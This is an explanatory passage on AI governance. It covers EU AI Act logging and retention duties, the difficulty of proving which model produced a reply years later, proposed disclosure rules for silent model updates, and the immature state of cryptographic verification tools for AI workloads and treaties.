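Existing law requires records, which are much easier to supply than proofs. The EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026), a paper on testing model updates, cites the Act's duties to log a system's activity and monitor it after release. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) explains that companies must keep certain technical documents for ten years and automatic logs for at least six months. None of these duties requires a cryptographic proof that a particular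 model produced a particular reply.

Ku and Siddiqui warn that a company may have withdrawn a model by the time someone questions one of its decisions. To answer a challenge years later, the company would need the old weights as well as the prompt, the reply and the seed. Keeping the weights takes little storage, about 200 GB for the 4-bit version of Maverick. But if the company deletes its logs after six months, it can no longer prove the replies.

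*Silent Updates* proposes rules that would make proofs more useful. Providers would have to disclose changes to a released model when its behaviour shifts enough to meet set criteria, and outside evaluators would get legal protection for testing the model. A regulator could then use proofs to check whether a provider had changed the weights without disclosing the change.

As of early December 2026, no AI company is publicly known to supply such proofs to its customers routinely. Anthropic released FlashProve as a research prototype, and Attestable described its speeds as alpha results. On 1 December, David (in Somerville) (2026) wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a blog review of the field, that the tools for checking a treaty were not ready to deploy. A treaty that paused AI training now would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.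 Better verification tools would allow the data centres to be switched back on.
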